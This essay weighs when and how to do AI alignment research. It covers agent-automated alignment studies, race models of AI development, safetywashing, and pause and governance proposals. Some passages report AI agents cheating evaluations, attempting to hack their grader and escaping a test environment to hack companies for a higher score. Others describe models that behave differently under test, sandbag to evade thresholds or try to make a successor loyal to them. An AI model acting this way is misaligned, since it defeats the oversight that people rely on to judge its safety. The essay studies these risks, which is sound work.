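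Chen and colleagues ran their larger study through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
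| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something false under pressure, against its own information |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
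| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any result. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small, publicly available model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared it with the others.

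The team scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The average was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The team also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

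For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

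The comparison was far from even, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that agents can cheaply try far more ideas than people can. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

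The team caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, and none of the methods the team reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The team also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", is a fairer description.

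In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working out how to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than April's failure on a commercial model, because people would need weaker AIs to help align stronger ones. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

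### Where agents fail

Outside Anthropic, a Princeton-led team tested agents on research with no score to improve (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, one about the "personas" that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differs from the data a model usually receives. Claude had six days, $3,000 of AI use and rented chips to answer each question. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

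The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, often similar to the researchers' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. On one project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers told the agents about many of the flaws that the researchers later found. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

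Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. These weaknesses may still fade. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, found the four most common failures less often in the strongest agents than in the weakest. But agents that make fewer mistakes when reproducing known results won't necessarily be better at judging which results are worth having.

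### What automation leaves to people

If a funder expects agents to do alignment experiments at $4 an hour, paying people $150 an hour to do the same experiments now looks wasteful. The same money would buy about 37 times as many hours of agents' work, not counting the cost of chips. For this kind of work, automation is a stronger argument for waiting than any Hanson had in 2019.

The agents, however, depended on work that people had already done. Researchers had named each of the ten failures and built tests for it, and the agents drew heavily on published ideas. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on an approach from 2023. In a sycophancy trial without the literature survey, the agents closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. With only one run, that difference could be chance. It could also understate the value of earlier research, since Claude had presumably learned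 much of that research in training.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. He expects agents to become good at running experiments, but he counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, which is harder to automate. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its April study, that checking results may become the bottleneck if agents can produce endless ideas.

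Checking is difficult because the decisive test would be to release a powerful AI and see whether it does something catastrophic, which nobody can do safely. People have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence instead. Bowkis and colleagues fear that agents could produce a large body of such evidence that is convincing but wrong, without intending to deceive anyone. The agents' mistakes may look unlike human ones, and copies of the same model may repeat them across hundreds of studies.

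Suppose there is an even chance that a new model secretly pursues its own aims, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. But if they all depend on one assumption that still has a one-in-ten chance of being false, and they provide no evidence if it is, the chance is about 5 per cent. An official who approved the model without noticing the shared assumption would underestimate the risk about fiftyfold.

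In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks people are fairly good at judging ordinary experimental science, so they could safely automate much of the experimental alignment work first, then use that automated work to help automate the conceptual part. The plan would still require people who can recognise good experiments to be ready when the AI agents are.

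AI agents may have little time to do alignment research before AGI arrives. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that developers can judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement. Agents may therefore do more to speed up building AGI than making it safe. Chen and colleagues also worry that serious failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and tests that long are slow even for agents.

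Whether to postpone experiments also depends on why AGI is distant. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 because AI progress has stalled can't count on much better automated researchers in 2030. They can use agents like today's, which are good at improving a score but poor at choosing a research question. If AGI is distant only because the last few steps are hard, excellent research agents might arrive long before it, and postponing experiments would make more sense.

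### Unfinished theory as a starting point

Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, that slow theoretical work is still useful even if AIs may soon automate research. He is thinking of agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, which began before modern language models and has few practical uses so far. In his view, even a hopelessly incomplete theory can give future AIs doing research something to develop. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study.

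On this view, partial progress is valuable even if people could never have finished the work themselves. They only need to understand the problem well enough to give useful instructions and recognise whether the AIs are pursuing the right question. David Manheim, one of the two people who replied, agreed strongly and added that superintelligence might come long after early AGI, and that aligning early AGI would not necessarily make superintelligence safe.

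In the other reply, Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing. But he argued that if AGI is only months or a few years away, working on that paper takes time from testing current models or from governance. He guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. He also feared that a mistaken theory would mislead AI researchers, and wondered whether theorists liked the argument because it justified their jobs.

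Anthropic's experiments give each side some support. In April, the agents made much less progress when they all started from the same place, and even a vague hint about where to begin helped a lot. In August, Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. But those agents could use a score to check whether an idea was working, and agent foundations has nothing like it. Starting points, good or bad, probably matter more when nobody can measure progress. The agents' habit of following the dominant literature also makes Charbel-Raphaël's fear of entrenched mistakes more credible.

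His objection from opportunity cost is weaker when AGI is distant. If it is twenty years away, theorists aren't neglecting an emergency, and people may find a theory's mistakes before anyone hands it to an AI. But researchers also have less need to hand over unfinished work in a hurry. The best use of a few extra years might be to explain the problem clearly and try to refute the leading answers, rather than extend one theory as far as possible.

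### What keeps its value

Methods of measurement have some of the best evidence of remaining useful. Researchers introduced the weak-teacher experiment and its score in 2023, and in 2026 Anthropic could give both to agents that didn't exist when the experiment was designed. Particular tests become outdated much faster. CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in reproducing research, appeared in 2024, and *RECLAIM* reports that recent models have effectively mastered it. Anthropic's pre-release audits also didn't reveal how badly misaligned some of its models were, as later cybersecurity incidents showed, and Anthropic has since added new tests. Knowledge of how to build a good test remains useful, for instance knowing to keep one benchmark hidden from whoever is trying to improve the score.

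Clear problem statements stay useful even longer. A researcher in 2045 may have no use for the debate systems of 2018, but will probably still need to know why a human judge can be fooled. But a problem statement may assume a kind of AI that nobody builds, which would make it less useful.

Training people also seems worthwhile, since they can move from one problem to the next. Geoffrey Irving helped propose debate in 2018 and is one of Bowkis's co-authors. Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on the weak-teacher experiment in 2023 and on the August 2026 study. Two careers are weak evidence, but experience does help with the work that agents do worst. The researchers who reviewed the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues could spot a bad argument partly because they had spent months on the same question. Many researchers will leave the field over twenty years, so the benefit will last only if researchers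 keep teaching others.

Fixes for one model's faults lose their value fastest. The method that won in April had no clear effect when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models, and agents can now search for a replacement within two days. Companies still need such fixes for the products they sell today, so a funder who expects AGI in 2045 can leave most of that work to them.

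## Whether alignment research without governance lowers or raises the risk

Companies pay to fix their models' faults because faulty models are harder to sell. Some critics think this makes alignment research dangerous, because the extra sales fund more powerful models, which may arrive before anyone can align or govern them.

Even research with no commercial value could raise the risk. Developers might respond to each safety improvement by moving faster. Officials might also lose interest in regulating AI once researchers have fixed the visible faults, even if worse ones remain.

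### Nielsen's case against alignment research

The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Superintelligence would accelerate science, which might lead to the discovery of a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity. Keeping AI under human control would then not be enough, because some people would use it to do harm. A company can train its own model to refuse harmful requests, but militaries, open-source projects and criminals can build models that don't, or remove the safeguards from existing ones. Nielsen thinks the only protection would be a kind of governance that hardly exists today.

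Nielsen's main example of research that brings this danger closer is learning from human feedback. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to please users, governments and the media. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects later alignment methods to have the same effect.

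He calls most alignment research "market-supplied safety", because companies have good commercial reasons to pay for it. He therefore thinks one more person would nearly always do more good working on things the market neglects, such as governance, a slowdown or better defences across society. He accepts that some alignment work is important. But he believes many people doing it at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of extinction or something similarly bad, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

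Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, the outcome depends entirely on whether it is aligned. Nielsen replied that companies would probably supply plenty of alignment research in that case too. He suspects that past research has brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that only one would dominate, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

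Nielsen's case contains some tension. If companies would do the same research anyway, a researcher's choice to join or refuse hardly changes how fast AI advances. To do much harm, a researcher has to give companies something they would otherwise have lacked for a long time. Human feedback may have been an example, since researchers were developing it years before ChatGPT. Someone who joins a large company team today probably adds less to both danger and safety. Nielsen doesn't estimate how much later a popular chatbot would have arrived without human feedback, so his example can't show how large the effect was.

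### How far safety and capability overlap

The overlap between safety and capability is easier to study. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined these into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation in the models' scores as possible, which was about 71 per cent. For each safety test, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capability.

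A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people or AI judges like the answers (two tests) | 62% and 79% |
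| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Questions used to study the supervision of stronger AI (two tests) | 78% and 89% |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three tests) | −88% to −81% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests rose closely with capability. A company could improve these scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". On some other tests, more capable models tended to do worse, so these problems are unlikely to go away by themselves.

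A later audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this. It ran tests of AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The score's correlation with a test of general knowledge was 71 per cent when it gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but 16 per cent when it counted only the safe records. Whether a test tracks capability can therefore depend on the scoring method, as Ren and colleagues had also found with tests of whether models know how uncertain they are.

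The audit also gives a reason to be cautious about all these figures. Its 16 per cent correlation was 85 per cent when it included only its first nine models. Ren and colleagues used more than nine models, but all of them were released by 2024.

Neither study measured capability spillover directly. A high correlation shows that stronger models do better on a safety test, not that safety research makes models stronger. Researchers can still use it to see where to be careful. For example, training a model to give answers people like will often make it more useful, because people like competent answers. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable.

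This advice answers only part of Nielsen's criticism. Resistance to jailbreaks has little to do with general ability, but a bank may refuse to buy a model that lacks this resistance. Alignment research can therefore bring in money for AI development without making any model more capable. Work that doesn't help sell a product, such as developing a test that shows a model is too dangerous to release, is least open to his objection.

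### When safer technology leads to a faster race

Companies may also use better safety methods to take more risks, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to build the first powerful AI, which economists have since extended.

In their model, safety slows a team down. Each team's score is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

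Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by Δ. The most safety the leader can choose without tempting its rival to cut corners and overtake is

Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* at 0.5, this comes to 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the leader chose 0.8, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That would be worth about 0.5 to the rival, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win.

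The original model leaves out alignment research, but it is easy to add. If research reduces how much each unit of safety slows a team by a quarter, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8 and stay ahead, which halves the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. But suppose research instead gives both teams 0.2 of safety without slowing them down. Cutting corners is then less dangerous for the rival, and so more tempting. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce the safety it adds itself from 0.6 to 0.4. Its total safety is still 0.6, and it moves faster.

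If the teams are evenly matched, the results are reversed. Neither team will accept even a slight disadvantage in the race for the sake of safety, but both keep safety measures that don't set them back. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams and greater enmity can increase the danger and, to their surprise, so can letting teams know more about each other.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let companies decide how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

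*s* = *A* × *X*^α / *p*^θ

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety and *p* is its performance. *A* is the productivity of safety work, and α measures how well safety scales with computing power. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is high, companies pay a large "safety tax", meaning that an aligned system costs much more than an equally capable unaligned one.

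Jensen and colleagues found that when companies are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β, where β measures how well performance scales. The table applies the same equations to research that doubles *A*. Two identical companies start with a total risk of 27 per cent. Safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, and each unit of computing power costs a tenth of the prize for winning. Each company would lose as much in a disaster as it would gain by winning.

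| θ | Risk if companies don't change their spending | Risk after companies adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 18% |
| 1 | 15% | 22% |

Better safety methods reduce the risk in every row, but competition cancels some of the gain. When θ is 1, it cancels more than half, because companies more than double their spending on performance and spend less on safety. Research does the most good when a safe system can also perform well, but that kind of research is also the most likely to make AI easier to sell.

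### When companies race towards a bad bet

A company may join a race even if it would rather nobody reached AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though the one that builds AGI can expect to be worse off than if nobody had built it.

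A simplified case with five equal companies shows why. Winning is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. For the winner, AGI is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. But if the other four are racing, a company that stays out can expect −60. A company that joins can expect −52, because it has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the companies suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well hope to win.

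If alignment research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 40 per cent, the five companies still race and everyone is safer. But suppose all five had agreed to stop. At 60 per cent, a company that broke the agreement and built AGI alone could expect −20, so the agreement would hold without enforcement. At 40 per cent it could expect +20, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result from a model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which a low risk can keep two firms racing forever and a high risk rules this out.

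Alignment research helps most when developers would build AGI regardless, and it can do harm when fear is the main thing holding them back. With several companies already racing, the first case looks closer to the present, but some developers might still pause if the danger became obvious enough.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when AGI arrives if there are few companies, but raises that risk if there are many. A safety method that saves computing power partly amounts to giving companies more resources, so it might have a similar effect.

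Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may lead a company to delay a release so it can learn from its rivals' experiments. They also find that a race to the bottom is more likely when companies' technologies are more alike. Shared alignment methods could therefore make such a race more likely if they cause rival systems to fail in the same ways.

A regulator could keep more of the gain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one company whose regulator limits both delays and the loss of service to customers. If the company diverts computing power from serving customers to safety research, capability research stays on schedule. The extra safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. These figures depend on assumed levels of risk, and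 the regulator's task would be complicated by safety work that also advances capability.

All these models assume that companies have some idea of the risk and respond to it sensibly. Real developers may be overconfident. If a company already believes its model is safe, making the model safer gives it no new reason to speed up, so less of the safety benefit is lost. But a company that mistakes a small safety improvement for a large one may speed up by more than the improvement justifies.

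### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Wei Dai, who argued with Hanson about starting early, raised a further danger in a 2025 post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can understand. These people are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while they know a legible problem is unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may go ahead without solving them.

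Suppose a company could already build AGI but is waiting for researchers to solve a legible problem, which will take six years. Solving an illegible problem will take nine years. If more researchers join the work on the legible problem and solve it in four years, the company will launch two years earlier, when the illegible problem is still five years from being solved instead of three. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems can have little value or even do harm, because it brings the launch forward. He prefers work on illegible problems, including attempts to make them legible.

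Dai's argument counts against only some alignment research, and it depends on the company being willing to delay its launch. If the company would launch after five years regardless, solving the legible problem in four would leave one problem unsolved at launch instead of two. The legible problem might also be the one most likely to kill people. In the race models, companies launch systems they know to be dangerous, which makes Dai's warning less important.

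A problem can also become harder to see when researchers appear to solve it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on tests to make important decisions about releasing models. But models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and they behave differently when tested. A method that trains a model to pass the tests could leave the bad behaviour in place and remove the evidence that had worried officials.

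Officials can also misread an accurate score. Wang and colleagues audited a test in which models classify agent records as safe or unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models. All five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones, but an official who saw only the ranking might choose the useless program over them.

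It is less clear that visible fixes reduce the demand for regulation. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT popular enough to help start a race, but ChatGPT's release also gave MIRI hope for a halt to AI development. Companies may want rules too, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris.

### How distance changes the balance

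Speeding up AI progress adds more risk when AGI is further away, because it takes more time from safety research. Suppose an alignment project reduces the eventual risk from AGI by a tenth but makes all AI progress 10 per cent faster. Suppose also that other researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. If AGI is three years away, the project brings it forward by about three months and still lowers the risk by about 7 per cent. If AGI is 20 years away, the project brings it forward by almost two years and raises the risk by about 9 per cent. The two effects cancel out if AGI is 11 years away.

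The example assumes that nobody else would have produced the same acceleration. If another company would have discovered the technique two years later, the project would bring AGI forward by only about two months, even if AGI were 20 years away, and would lower the risk by about 8 per cent. So Nielsen's objection applies most strongly to early work that has a large commercial payoff and that nobody else was about to do.

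In Soares's 25-year model, AGI arriving two years sooner is decisive if it was 25 or 26 years away, but makes no difference if it was ten or 60 years away. A forecaster whose estimate changes from ten years to 26 therefore has more reason both to begin the research and to avoid spillover.

People who want the benefits of AGI soon may accept some acceleration. People who can wait gain little from it and should be more careful about spillover, even if both groups have the same forecast. For those who expect a governance regime, it also matters whether AGI would arrive first. If a treaty will take 19 years and AGI is 20 years away, bringing AGI forward by two years means the treaty comes too late.

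With a long timeline, people can also choose their research more carefully. A safeguard that companies will use immediately may be worth having if AGI is three years away, even if it helps them sell more. If AGI is 20 years away, researchers outside the companies can do more good by working on problems that companies have little reason to study and officials don't yet understand.

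## What alignment research and a governance regime need from each other

A regulator with the power to stop an AI project would need to know when to use that power. Somebody would have to show that a model was dangerous, check that the company had stopped work on it, and judge when work could safely start again. Alignment researchers, for their part, often can't examine the most advanced models, and companies are free to ignore what they find. Putting off either alignment research or governance until the other is finished may delay both.

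### From an incident to a pause

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. The agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Researchers had long studied this kind of cheating, but Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

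Research still affected how people understood the attack. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited that investigation and described agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. Without such analysis, officials could easily have treated the attack as one company's security lapse.

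In September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, following a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A governance regime would need many decisions like this, based on test evidence and made before the public can use a model.

But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could have released the model anyway. It also had a commercial reason to hold back, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Neither decision shows what a company would do if the tests counted against a product that customers liked and a rival was about to overtake the company. Neither decision stopped anyone else from going ahead.

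Many people inside the companies seem to see this problem. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down don't exist yet. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text.

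The timing doesn't prove that the attack prompted the statement. Anthropic had already said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development, because society and safety research might not keep up with the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

### Choosing a threshold

A regime that acts only after an attack may act too late, so its designers need an earlier sign of danger. IFP, a US think tank, proposes an "if-then" approach. Experts would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. This approach should appeal to people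 who think AGI is distant, because it would place little burden on companies until they reach a threshold.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the time of GPT-4, already tied pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, of whom 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Agreeing on this is easier when nobody has to define "sufficiently".

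*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives two more concrete examples: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The report suggests these as signs that planners should stop relying on long timelines. They are not meant as legal limits, but a regulator could start from them.

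Such thresholds would need regular maintenance. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to separate them. A law that named a benchmark in 2026 could be useless by 2028, long before AGI if it arrives in 2045. They recommend hidden tests, frequent replacements and several indicators at once, all of which require people to keep working on measurement. The companies can best measure how much of their research AI does, but they may not want to share the answer.

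A company might also train its model to do badly on whichever test triggered a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the employees' statement, suggests that auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. The group thinks such cheating is probably detectable. But if a model hid its abilities for its own reasons, the company's research might contain no trace of it.

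### What an extra year would be for

Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023 because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the time. He compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology in bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time, including interpretability, more testing and better day-to-day operations.

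A year or two is very little compared with Soares's 25-year example, and in that example it would decide the outcome only if researchers had nearly finished. The United States could also gain only about that much time by acting alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped, partly because they now learn so much from American models. An international agreement could provide years or even decades.

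Researchers need access as well as time. In the first of three steps in Amodei's plan, each company would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check both how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave, and would report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, which he thinks will partly need government support, and the third is coordination with authoritarian states.

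Other researchers would still see very little. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that companies should again publish how they build their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020, because this would help the wider scientific community work on alignment. Publication would also help rivals build stronger models. Evaluators inside a company can examine its methods without publishing them, which avoids that problem, but a handful of evaluators can't replace a whole research field.

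In November Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he now outlined a law based on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- companies must have their models tested and audited
- outside evaluators must work inside the companies
- speed limits must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
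- developers must pace the frontier as a whole

He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. But a government-enforced speed limit could delay AGI, so it would be a governance regime even if nobody called it a pause.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei must assume good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Zvi thinks even the best practice at Anthropic is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, companies cannot make AGI safe by carefully applying what is known now, and the length of any delay should depend on how much researchers still have to discover. Amodei also runs one of the companies that the law would cover, which gives him inside knowledge and an obvious interest in a law that lets his company continue.

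### Computing power and a duty to use results

Companies could use a slowdown to make money without doing any extra safety work. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes rules on how companies use their computing power and how much risk they may take. Its forecasters put the proposals together in about a week and call them tentative.

| Rule | What companies would have to do | A weakness that the group admits |
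|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve outside customers | They could prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares | Use, for example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes when AI is less capable and the time is less valuable |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that are at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
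| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk of disaster below, for example, 1% a month | Companies will press the assessors for low estimates |

The 25 per cent minimum would be a large change. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, based on staff labelling the work as best they could. Gan adds that the company manages all its computing as a single pool, so an auditor would have no proper accounts to check.

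Auditors would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the results with every competitor. But companies would keep their most advanced methods out of any experiment they had to publish, so the research might have little bearing on their best models. The group suggests setting the minimum share at 5 per cent at first, so that little is lost if all of it goes to capability research, and raising it once the rules work.

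A cruder regime would need less from researchers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent the training of dangerously powerful models by restricting access to computing power. An inspector who only has to stop large training runs doesn't need to know whether a project is about safety. But this only halts development, and whoever then decides which work may continue would need to know that.

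The risk ceiling comes closest to requiring companies to use what alignment researchers find. If researchers discovered a training method that was much safer but ten times less efficient, a company that adopted it voluntarily would fall behind. Under a ceiling, adopting the method would lower the company's assessed risk and might be the only way to keep operating. Or suppose a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. A slowdown alone would leave that model in use, but a ceiling would give the company a strong reason to withdraw it.

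However, a ceiling rewards companies for being safe now, and the group concedes that the ceiling may do too little for long-term alignment research. A theory that takes fifteen years to develop won't lower any company's risk score in the meantime, so it would need separate funding even under a strict regime.

### When a halt may end

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there was scientific consensus and public support for lifting it. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* appeared. Officials would have to decide whose agreement counts as scientific consensus, and experts disagree strongly about how hard alignment is.

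In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws proposed a different standard in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to work together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. But there is no common unit for measuring the two. Safety research could also be moving faster than capability research while the remaining danger was still enormous.

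The risk ceiling is at least specific, but it is hardly reassuring. If three companies each carry a 1 per cent risk every month, the chance of disaster passes 40 per cent in about 17 months and reaches about 60 per cent in 30 months. To keep the total below 1 per cent over those 30 months, each company would have to stay under about 1 in 9,000 a month. The AI Futures Project chose its figure as an example of what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, and notes that aviation regulators tolerate a far smaller chance of catastrophic failure.

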